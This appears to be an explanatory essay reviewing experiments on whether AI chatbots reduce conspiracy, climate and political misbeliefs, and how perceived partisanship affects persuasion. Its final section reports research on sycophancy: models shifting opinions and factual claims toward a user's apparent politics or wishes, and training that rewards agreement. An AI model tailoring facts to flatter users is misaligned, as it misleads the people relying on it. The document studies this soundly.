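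Deference to AI doesn't explain the results. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that belief fell more among people who trusted AI more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-step trust scale. But it still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and belief fell by a similar amount. For health conspiracies, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, even concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing that they are AI. A person who knew the details of every conspiracy theory might do just as well.

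### Beliefs that matter to the person

The miner has more at stake than someone who idly suspects that a government hid evidence of aliens. In both papers, participants rated how important the theory was to their personal beliefs or understanding of the world. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was smaller among people who rated the theory as more important. Among those who gave the highest rating, it was 5.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 11.4, so it was probably real but may have been tiny.

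The 2026 results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, belief fell by an average of 8.0 points among the 320 people who had called their theory very or extremely important and whose version included evidence. In the second, the full conversation lowered belief in people like them by 9.8 points more than unrelated talk did, compared with 14.7 points for everyone else. That gap could be due to chance, but the 2024 data showed the same pattern in a separate group of people, so beliefs probably do change less when they matter more to the people who hold them. They still change, which is hard to reconcile with the view that facts have no effect on such people.

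Rabb and colleagues studied beliefs with deeper roots in religious and ethnic identity. They recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory and had some of them discuss it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a group that talked about working from home, a result close to that for ordinary conspiracy theories. It also fell by 9.3 points more than in a group that only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, so condemnation without evidence achieved little. The effect was weaker among the quarter of participants who most strongly believed antisemitic conspiracy theories.

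### Smaller changes on climate

Climate change is a better test for the miner's case, but the results there are weaker. In *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, Hornsey and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 949 and 333 climate sceptics talked to ChatGPT. Participants became slightly less confident in the sceptical view they had started with. Their broader scepticism also fell a little in the second experiment, but the results differed between the experiments and did not last. Doubling the conversation from three rounds to six made no difference.

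In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues followed the conspiracy procedure more closely. They asked 1,947 people for their main reservation about climate change. The most common was the same as the miner's, that climate change has natural causes (15%). Others felt overwhelmed by the problem (10%) or worried about what climate policies would do to the economy (8%). One group then discussed their reservation with a model, another talked about something irrelevant, and a third read a standard *consensus message*, which tells people how widely climate scientists agree that humans are causing the warming.

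The conversation made people substantially less convinced of their own reservation, but the consensus message did not. Both slightly improved people's general views on climate change. The conversation increased willingness to make sacrifices more than the message did, and people who had it also gave more to a climate charity.

A consensus message mainly changes how much people think scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tried one on 10,527 people and measured its effects in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how much people's answers usually vary. The message improved their estimates of scientific agreement by a solid 0.47 standard deviations, but moved their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. The miner could learn from a sentence about scientific agreement whether experts are still arguing about the cause, but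 it wouldn't address his own reason for thinking the warming is natural.

Studies of related subjects have had similar results. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, 743 vaccine sceptics either talked to ChatGPT or read a fact sheet. Both groups became less likely to agree with false claims about COVID vaccines, but neither group's broader scepticism about vaccines changed. The conversation had little effect on people who mistrusted institutions. *Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,405 opponents of wind farms. Talking to ChatGPT made them less likely to agree with false claims, but it didn't always work better than fixed information. A tailored reply is therefore often better than a fact sheet, but a good fact sheet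 can sometimes work as well.

People can dislike what they are told and still learn from it, as the coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment did. *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes an older experiment in which people talked to an early chatbot about the climate. The sceptics were disappointed with the conversation but left it more supportive of the scientific consensus.

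### Why climate beliefs moved less

Part of the difference comes from what researchers measured. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated a single sentence, which was the subject of the whole conversation. A general measure of climate scepticism covers many beliefs, and someone can give up one of them and keep the rest. This fits Czarnek and colleagues' finding that specific reservations changed much more than general views. But measurement can't explain the whole difference, because Hornsey and colleagues also asked about the particular view each person began with and found only a small change.

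The comparison groups differed too. Costello and colleagues compared their conversations with small talk, which gives people no reason to change their minds. Hornsey and colleagues compared theirs with a press release summarising a climate science report, which is much harder to beat.

Some reservations about climate action also aren't factual mistakes. A person who feels overwhelmed may understand the science. Someone who worries about the cost of climate policy may be making a value judgement about who should pay.

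Familiarity with the arguments may also matter. Most people have heard the main arguments about climate change for years, but few people who doubt the moon landings have met anyone who knows how NASA hung the flag. In the 27-country test, the consensus message worked better on people who had heard it less often. *Just the Facts* gives this idea only mixed support. People who said they had already heard many arguments against their conspiracy theory changed their belief about as much as everyone else, but people who had found those arguments weak changed theirs less. Perhaps an assistant changes beliefs when it has something new and convincing to offer.

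The remaining explanation is identity. Czarnek and colleagues found that Republicans' reservations weakened substantially, though less than those of Democrats or independents. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, conversations about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, a highly partisan topic, lowered belief by 10.6 points.

A study of people who already worried about the climate gives another reason not to attribute every false belief to identity. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,201 such people, who often overrate small personal actions to reduce emissions and underrate large ones. Some participants tried to learn which actions matter most by talking to a model that had figures on emissions savings and instructions to tailor its advice. Others talked to an ordinary model, searched the web or did nothing.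 They all then ranked 14 actions by how much they reduce emissions.

People who used the specialised model ranked the actions slightly more accurately than people who did nothing, with an average error of 4.01 compared with 4.26. Their advantage over people who had searched the web (4.18) was not statistically significant. The ordinary model barely helped. On a simpler measure, rating each action's effect as small, moderate or large, the groups did not differ.

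These participants wanted to reduce emissions and had no obvious reason to resist the answer. They still learned little, so identity can't fully explain the small effects among sceptics. Unlike in the other studies, participants started the conversation themselves and didn't know that a test would follow, which is closer to how people normally use an assistant. They also had to absorb a list of comparisons, while a conspiracy believer has to reconsider one claim.

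The specialised model made people more willing to take high-impact actions than a web search did, but the improvement in their rankings didn't explain this. Facts were the main reason conspiracy beliefs changed, but something else in the conversations with the specialised model seems to have affected what people planned to do. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that users who become more willing to act have also become better informed.

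### How long the effect lasts

Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in their first 2024 experiment again after ten days and after two months. Belief in the conspiracy theories had not risen significantly either time. About 14% of the participants didn't reply, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. The effect was unusually durable compared with the effects of fact-checks that wore off during the pandemic.

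Later studies found that the effects faded more. Czarnek and colleagues estimated that 35% to 40% of the effect on climate views remained after a month. Remshard and colleagues report that the effect in Hornsey and colleagues' study had disappeared after two weeks. The change in people's intentions to refuse a COVID vaccine had also shrunk a month after they talked to ChatGPT.

Rabb and colleagues' results show how much such estimates depend on the calculation. They compared each person's change right after the conversation with their change about five weeks later, and concluded that 49% of the effect remained. But among the people who had the conversation, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and had risen to only 70.3 by the follow-up, so about 80% of the original drop remained. Much of the apparent fading came from the comparison group, whose average belief had declined in the meantime.

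Corrections to conspiracy theories may last longer than corrections to climate scepticism because fewer people repeat the theories. Someone who stops believing that the moon landings were fake may not hear the theory again for months, while a climate sceptic can hear that warming is part of a natural cycle on the radio that evening. No study here tested this directly, but it fits Nyhan's argument about repetition.

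People also don't seem to become better at judging other claims by themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations build no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones, although in the 2024 experiments belief in other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after the conversation. The miner may need another answer when he hears a new argument.

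### Are conspiracy theories a fair model for group identity?

A person can hold a belief strongly without their place in a group depending on it. Someone can be certain that the CIA killed President Kennedy and lose no friends by changing their mind. Identity-protective cognition depends on the risk of such social losses. The question about importance to someone's worldview doesn't measure that risk, because a solitary enthusiast might also give a theory the highest rating.

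*Just the Facts* came closer by asking participants whether their friends and family had said they agreed with the theory. The analysis found no reliable sign that the conversation worked less well when more of them had said so. But in the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed most, the effect was 7.3 points, compared with about 13 for the whole sample. The experiment was too small to tell whether that gap is real, so it can't rule out that agreement among friends and family makes a belief harder to change.

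The results on antisemitic and election-fraud conspiracy theories suggest that evidence still changes beliefs tied to religion, ethnicity or party. But the participants were paid volunteers who agreed to spend half an hour on a survey, and the most committed believers may never sign up. Participants also had to read replies that a real user could have closed after one line. The conspiracy experiments are therefore good evidence that an invested user who reads the answer can learn from it, but weaker evidence about how many will read it, or how much a person will change when a whole community holds the belief.

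The best estimate for the miner comes from the climate studies. If the assistant answers his actual reason for thinking that the warming is natural, he will probably become less sure of it. His general view of climate change will shift less, and perhaps a third of the effect will remain after a month.

A person can also change their mind without telling anyone. In the second 2024 experiment, people who had discussed their conspiracy theory with the model said they were more willing to ignore or argue with others who believed it. But they were telling a researcher what they would do, and arguing with a stranger online risks far less than disagreeing with coworkers.

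## Does it matter which side the user thinks the assistant is on?

In most of the experiments so far, people had no reason to see the chatbot as an opponent. The miner might, if he has heard politicians call AI "woke" or assumes that a Californian technology company dislikes coal. *Perceived partisanship* is the user's belief that an assistant favours a political side, whether or not it does. In the experiment that tested this most directly, the belief reduced a chatbot's effect by about a quarter.

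Psychologists have studied distrusted sources since the 1940s. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale four articles on disputed questions of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical nuclear submarine, and varied the name at the end of each article. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others read that the same article was from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

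In Hovland and Weiss's study, students moved towards an article's conclusion in a net 23% of cases when the article came from a trusted source, and in 6.6% when it came from a distrusted one. Yet they did equally well on a quiz about the facts in the articles, whichever source they came from. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's reaction as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". Four weeks later, the two groups' opinions had moved by similar amounts, perhaps because students no longer connected the arguments with their authors. But the main analysis covers only 61 students, and someone who opens the same app every day is reminded of the source each time, so a developer shouldn't count on distrust wearing off.

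Oppenheimer probably seemed both more expert and more honest than *Pravda*, so this experiment can't show which of the two mattered. In 2013, Guillory and Geraci varied expertise and trustworthiness separately and found that corrections worked better from more trustworthy sources but no better from more expert ones. Later research has mostly agreed, and *Processing political misinformation*, the 2017 study of Trump's supporters, also concludes that trustworthiness matters more for corrections. But in *Vaccination against misinformation*, trustworthy sources did no better than expert ones. On balance, expertise alone is unlikely to reassure a suspicious miner.

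### Messengers who speak against their own side

People may trust a speaker more when the speaker's words hurt the speaker's own side. Adam Berinsky tested this in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), using the rumour that President Obama's health reform would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010, about 1,600 Americans read one of four news stories, or none. One story reported only the rumour. Another added a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, a group for older Americans. The other two included that correction and a denial from a politician, who was a Republican senator in one story and a Democratic congressman in the other.

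The Republican had little to gain by defending Obama's law, so his denial should have carried more weight. Of the people who read his denial, 58% rejected the rumour, compared with 50% of those who read no story. But his story did not do reliably better than the other two corrections. Its lead was larger among the roughly half of participants who passed two attention checks, but still fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Within a week, the differences between the stories had faded.

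The Democrat's denial may have reduced support for the reform. Among attentive readers, support was lowest after the story that quoted him, and significantly lower than after the story that quoted the Republican. This is one comparison among many, so it could be a fluke, but it suggests that a messenger from the wrong side can correct a belief and still reduce support for the policy.

Using unexpected sources is sensible but not well proven. A Republican's denial is strong evidence because he would be unlikely to make it if the rumour were true. An assistant can similarly quote people who had reason to hope for a different answer. For example, it could tell the miner that in the late 1970s and 1980s, Exxon's own scientists accurately forecast warming from fossil fuels. None of these studies tested whether a chatbot's answer works better when it cites a source like that.

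### Warning people that ChatGPT leans against them

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied how people respond when told that a chatbot favours the other party. They first asked Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, including that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. They chose beliefs that wouldn't all suit one party. About 93% of respondents held at least one.

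Each of the 2,144 participants then discussed one such belief with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The model had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4 before and after the discussion.

Just before the conversation, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read that it contained a lot of material from mainstream media, academics and progressive websites, while Democrats read that it drew heavily on cable news, X and conservative websites.

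The last group read a similar warning and some facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised the Democratic Party. Both groups also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed. The facts were all true, so a critic could make OpenAI look like an ally of either party without saying anything false.

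| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement (points) | Reduction compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| General notice about bias | 1.17 | 2% |
| Warning that ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Similar warning with Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

The general notice made no measurable difference, but both partisan warnings did. The estimated reduction was 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Adding Altman's politics to the warning made little further difference, and that difference could easily be chance.

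The strongest warning also made complete changes of mind less common. Among people who had strongly agreed with the belief at the start, 34.4% gave it up entirely after an ordinary conversation, compared with 22.1% of those who had read the warning. These figures come from the published version of the study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

People who read the strongest warning still moved 72% as far as those who read no warning. But this figure assumes that the conversation caused the whole 1.20-point fall. Everyone in the main analysis talked to the model about economics, so the experiment can't show how much ratings would have fallen if people had answered the question twice without the conversation. If answering twice accounted for 0.2 points of the fall, the warning would have removed about a third of the conversation's real effect.

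### Distrustful users argue more

People who distrust a chatbot could stop making an effort, dismiss what it tells them, or argue back. To find out which happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison used another AI model to compare pairs of transcripts and pick the more argumentative and the more dismissive participant in each. Participants who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. They were not noticeably more dismissive, though dismissive replies were too rare to measure well.

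DiGiuseppe and Robison think this pattern fits motivated reasoning best, because people seemed to be producing counterarguments to protect their party loyalties. But the response could also be sensible, since someone who hears that an adviser is biased ought to ask harder questions. The warnings also reduced belief change whether or not the participant's own party tends to hold the belief, which is easier to explain by distrust of the speaker than by a wish to defend the party's position.

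An assistant does better with a user who argues than with one who leaves, because objections show which evidence the user needs. Unlike the paid participants, the miner could close the chat. People who read the strongest warning were also less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, and slightly less trusting of chatbots in general. These effects could matter more than the 28% if they keep people from asking more questions.

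A political setting seems to weaken evidence more when it is hostile. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found in 2023 that people were just as receptive to policy arguments when the leader of their own party took the opposite position. But Jin Woo Kim found that the effect of information about Obama's health law fell from 6 percentage points to 3 when the information came in an uncivil form after an exercise that strengthened people's party loyalties.

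Telling people that an assistant is trying to persuade them seems to do less damage than telling them it has a political lean. In the conspiracy experiment, disclosing the aim to persuade did not reliably make the conversations less effective. People can still trust the facts of an assistant that is trying to persuade them, but a partisan lean gives them a reason to suspect that it picked facts to suit its side. This difference is uncertain because the conspiracy experiment could have missed a loss as large as the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

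### Slanted chatbots that still changed people's minds

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to build two fact-checking chatbots with visible political leanings. One searched left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning ideology. The other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and had instructions to reflect a right-leaning ideology. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbots had a lean, but participants saw a list of example outlets and colour-coded citations, blue for the left and red for the right, and most identified the lean correctly.

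In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, asking as many questions as they liked, and then rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight headlines.

When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in it rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When it correctly rejected a false headline, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85 points. Whether the user saw the chatbot as a political ally or an opponent made no detectable difference with false headlines. With true headlines, it made a small difference in the first experiment, mainly when both the chatbot and the headline it confirmed were politically distant from the user.

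That exception makes sense, because a liberal learns little when a right-leaning chatbot confirms good news for Republicans. The chatbot would probably do that even if the news were false. The Republican senator's denial was informative because people wouldn't expect it from him. By the same logic, people should also discount a politically distant chatbot when it rejects good news for their own side, but He and colleagues found no sign of that.

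People also believed the chatbots' incorrect verdicts. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point, roughly as much as a correct confirmation raised it. When it called a false headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. A verdict of "unverifiable" also usually lowered trust, including trust in true headlines in the first experiment, so an assistant that avoids giving an answer can still mislead people.

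The chatbots were right about most headlines, but the right-leaning one made more mistakes. It correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines, and the left-leaning one 88% to 91%. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. A person who chooses an assistant for its politics may get less accurate answers and still believe them.

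### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that perceived partisanship had a clear negative effect, while He and colleagues found almost none. The results may differ partly because of how participants learned about the lean. People who are explicitly warned that a chatbot may be biased against them hear an accusation and learn what to watch for. Those shown a list of news outlets have to infer the lean themselves, and may regard it as a feature of the product.

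The comparisons also differ. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared a chatbot that people had just heard was biased with one they had heard nothing about. He and colleagues compared two slanted chatbots and had no neutral one, so if people discounted both a little, the experiment could not have detected it. In fact, when participants checked true headlines that were politically distant from them, trust rose more if they saw the chatbot as fairly moderate than if they saw it as politically distant.

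The participants probably had less at stake in the headlines, too. Someone may have believed for decades that tax cuts pay for themselves, but they are unlikely to be as attached to a headline from the past few months. He and colleagues' chatbots also gave a plain verdict and nearly always linked to sources, including one or two from fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, so a user who distrusted the chatbot could check the evidence directly. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most.

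Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers describe their results. For true headlines, He and colleagues call the effect of using one's own side's chatbot negligible. Their figures imply that if we picked at random one rating from a person using their own side's chatbot and one from a person using the other side's, the own-side chatbot would produce the bigger rise in trust 11 percentage points more often than the smaller one. That is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 effect of DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning, so the two experiments may agree quite well on true headlines. The absence of any such effect for false headlines is harder to reconcile.

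### How users rate the slant of current models

Politicians already give the public warnings much like the ones in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Trump has often called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have argued that it reproduces human prejudice about race and sex.

Many Americans see a political lean in what models write. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared 24 models' answers to questions on 30 political topics. People saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Democrats often saw the lean too. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

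Those ratings date from spring 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. More recent evidence is more limited. DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their study around the start of 2026. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. But most people did not yet have strong opinions about it, so developers may still have time to influence what users think.

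An answer that people rate as slanted isn't necessarily wrong. Many of the topics involved trade-offs between values, where no answer is simply correct. People can also see a slant in a plain statement of fact, such as one about the cause of global warming.

When Westwood and colleagues also told models to answer neutrally, users saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) shows that the neutral answers also expressed more ambivalence. Ambivalence may be right for a question about abortion law, but it would be false balance on the cause of global warming. A developer who measured only perceived slant couldn't tell appropriate ambivalence from false balance.

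### Do people trust a machine more than a person?

Some researchers hoped that people would see a machine as neutral where they would suspect a person of taking sides. In earlier studies, Republicans did rate news and fact-checks as less biased when they thought AI had produced them. But more recent experiments with chatbots give little reason to expect a general advantage for AI.

Boissin and colleagues found no such advantage when they told some of their 955 participants that the model was an "expert". The test was imperfect because only 45% of those people clearly wrote about the speaker as a human, and 21% suspected an AI. But beliefs changed by similar amounts in both groups.

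Ballot and colleagues found that people were less open to a machine than to a supposed human on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Belief fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, none of whom would seem to know more about viruses than an AI does. Participants saw the human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. These results fit the idea that trustworthiness matters more than expertise.

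The result may overstate the human label's advantage. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, but had no matching group to exclude from the AI condition. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them would make the human label look more persuasive. Ballot and colleagues compared the excluded people with the others and found a difference only in gender, which did not account for the result, but they could not check every relevant trait.

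The two studies might differ because health matters more to people personally, or because attitudes to AI had worsened by the time of the COVID-19 experiment. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin says her result does not mean the source never matters. The source's effect may also depend on whom the AI replaces. In 2025, Benjamin Horne found that, among people who distrusted news organisations, warning labels on news worked better when they came from AI than from other sources. The miner might likewise trust an assistant more than a newspaper but less than a colleague.

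### When a chatbot from the user's own party disagrees

If people discount the other side, a developer might want to give each user an assistant that appears to share their politics. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a chatbot disagrees with the user. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and explain their view. Each person then talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

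After a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, people felt about 2 points cooler towards their party on a 100-point scale and thought its members' views were further from their own. They did not become more moderate on the issue. Their satisfaction with the conversation was 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale than that of people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them, and about as low as when a chatbot from the other party disagreed.

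When a chatbot from the other party agreed with users, it raised their warmth towards that party by about 4 points. Nearly all of these changes had disappeared a month later.

The issues people chose often involved values, so Kim and colleagues did not directly test whether a same-party chatbot can correct a factual belief. But their results give developers no reason to expect that a party label will help. The Republican senator's denial was credible because he was a real politician who might suffer politically for it. A chatbot that calls itself a Republican risks nothing. It is also lying, as it would be if it told the miner that it came from a mining family. Once he found out, he would be right to distrust everything else it had told him.

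### What an assistant can control

An assistant can't stop politicians from calling it biased, but it can control its wording. An even-handed answer to the miner would state the cause of the warming without calling his view a myth or telling his town to move on. Westwood and colleagues showed that a simple instruction to be neutral can reduce perceived slant, but they did not test whether people learned more from the neutral answers. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the chatbots' language and sources changed together, so the results can't show what slanted wording does by itself.

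An assistant can also cite sources from more than one political camp. Researchers have not properly tested this with a chatbot. Berinsky came closest when he added a Republican to a correction from neutral organisations, but the improvement was too small to be sure of. He and colleagues gave each chatbot outlets from one side plus fact-checkers, so they can't show whether mixing sides would have worked better. An assistant should choose the extra source for its accuracy. A poor article from the user's side would only make the answer look balanced, while Exxon's forecasts would give the miner evidence from a source with an opposing interest.

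The evidence on stating the maker's interests is weaker still. The nearest test is DiGiuseppe and Robison's use of facts about Altman, but those facts concerned his politics, not his company's profits, and the researchers presented them as part of a warning. A company that volunteers its own conflict of interest might seem more honest. The general notice about bias caused no measurable loss, though the experiment could have missed a loss of up to about a sixth. The notice also wasn't specific enough to help people judge an answer.

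Disclosing an interest may not be enough to protect people from biased advice. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimate was too high. When those advisers disclosed this, they gave more exaggerated advice, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. A model may not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but its users could also correct too little. If an assistant discloses an interest, it should also give users a way to check the answer, such as an independent source or the method behind a figure.

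The company behind the assistant has no obvious financial stake in whether the sun or human activity is warming the planet, so the assistant has little to disclose to the miner. The company has a much clearer stake in questions about how much electricity AI uses.

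## Do assistants change their factual answers to suit the user?

The miner and a climate campaigner might each ask about global warming in a way that shows which answer they hope for. The best current assistants would probably name the same cause to both. In tests from 2026, the most resistant model barely changed how likely it made a claim sound when the user seemed to believe it, though other leading models changed noticeably. Models changed more in which policies they favoured, how firmly they stated some facts, and which facts they left out. Users can easily miss such changes because each sees only one version of the answer.

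### How training can reward agreement

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models short biographies of invented users and then asked multiple-choice questions. On questions about philosophy and language-processing research, the largest model picked the answer that suited the user more than 90% of the time. Training on human preferences did not remove the tendency and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

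Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five chat assistants a year later. When the user suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by up to 27 percentage points. They also examined the kind of comparisons that developers use for preference training, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a person had marked as better.

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree with the user. Suppose a model is equally likely to write two replies that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. A second model, trained to predict the raters' choices, will score the agreeable reply higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. In the standard theory, training then multiplies the odds of the first model writing that reply by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how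 closely the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, and the model agrees 88% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this theoretical end point.

Raters may favor answers that agree with them even if they don't enjoy flattery, because someone who can't check an answer may judge its accuracy by how well it fits what they already think. A rater who shared the miner's view could sincerely mark the accurate reply as less reliable. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) uses an economic model to explain why a company whose users judge accuracy this way would make its AI sycophantic, even if the users know how the company has set it up.

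### Opinions shift with the user's politics

Most studies of political sycophancy measure whether a model changes its position on a policy. Policy questions rarely have one correct answer, so a model that leans left for one user and right for another may still give both users the same facts.

*Framing the Narrative* covers ten models and ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The researchers asked each question in the words of one side and then of the other, for example by changing "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". The change in wording moved the models' positions by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

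Building a political assumption into the question changed the models' answers more, by 1.14 points on average. But those questions made different claims, so a model could reasonably answer them differently.

The researchers also gave the models biographies of the user. When a biography said the user was liberal or conservative, every model they analysed shifted its answers towards that user's side. The gap between the answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. The biographies didn't vary people's jobs, so the study doesn't show what a model would infer from a user's twenty-two years of work underground.

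For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, researchers wrote 450 short news items about policy, each with evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment. Each prompt included an opinion, a description of a political group the user belonged to, both, or neither. Other AI models then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

Every model shifted towards the politics it associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that shifted most were often the least influenced by stated opinions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 wrote comments that were 15.8 points further right for users from right-leaning groups than for users from left-leaning ones, but it shifted slightly away from opinions that users stated. Comments from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B differed by only 4.6 points between groups but by 10.3 points between stated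 opinions. A developer who tested only stated opinions would therefore have thought that Kimi K2.5 adapted little to its users.

Disclosing both a group identity and an opinion had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. When the two conflicted, some models shifted toward the group's views. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B moved about 7 points to the right. A model that treated the miner this way would be responding to its idea of a typical miner and ignoring what he had written.

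These figures probably overstate how much assistants tailor their answers to ordinary questions. The prompts instructed the models to give an opinion and included the user's background as context, which invites some tailoring. The AI judges' scores also matched human ratings only moderately well in a check of 100 responses.

In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) found that four older models tended to move towards whichever argument the prompt contained. That would be a fault if the argument was weak, but a good argument can be a sound reason for a model to change its position. A test of sycophancy therefore has to separate the effect of the user's evidence from the effect of the user's wishes.

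### Asking about facts directly

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested whether assistants do this on 349 claims about the world, such as the claim that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression by more than a specified amount. For each claim, AI models wrote 32 prompts from imagined users who ranged from doubtful to convinced. The researchers removed prompts that contained new evidence. Two AI judges then estimated, as a probability, how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim.

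The score comes from fitting a line for each claim:

log-odds of the reply = α + β × log-odds of the prompt

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds used in Bayes' rule. The starting level α allows for some claims being more plausible than others. The slope β is how far the reply moves when the user's apparent belief moves by one unit. Botas and colleagues averaged the slopes and multiplied by 100, so a model scores 0 if its replies don't change with the user's apparent belief and 100 if they move as far as that belief does.

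If a model makes a claim sound 40% likely to a user who sounds 20% sure of it, a model with a score of 28 would make the same claim sound about 59% likely to a user who sounds 80% sure. With a score of 1, the figure would be close to 41%. The change is smaller for a claim the model rates as almost certainly false. Between the same two users, a score of 28 would raise 5% to about 10%.

The table shows the results for six of the leading models in August 2026. Their makers have released newer models since.

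| Model | Score when the user asks a question | Score when the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models in the study deferred to the user more when given a task. For example, the miner could ask for a letter telling his daughter's school to stop blaming coal for warming he believes is natural. A model that would correct him if he asked what causes the warming might write the letter without correcting him.

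A student preparing for a debate may want the case for one side, so following an instruction isn't always sycophantic. Botas and colleagues therefore counted only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered. In one, the user wanted a sign with an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. An assistant could likewise help the miner write a letter complaining about how the school discusses mining families, while correcting the claim about the cause.

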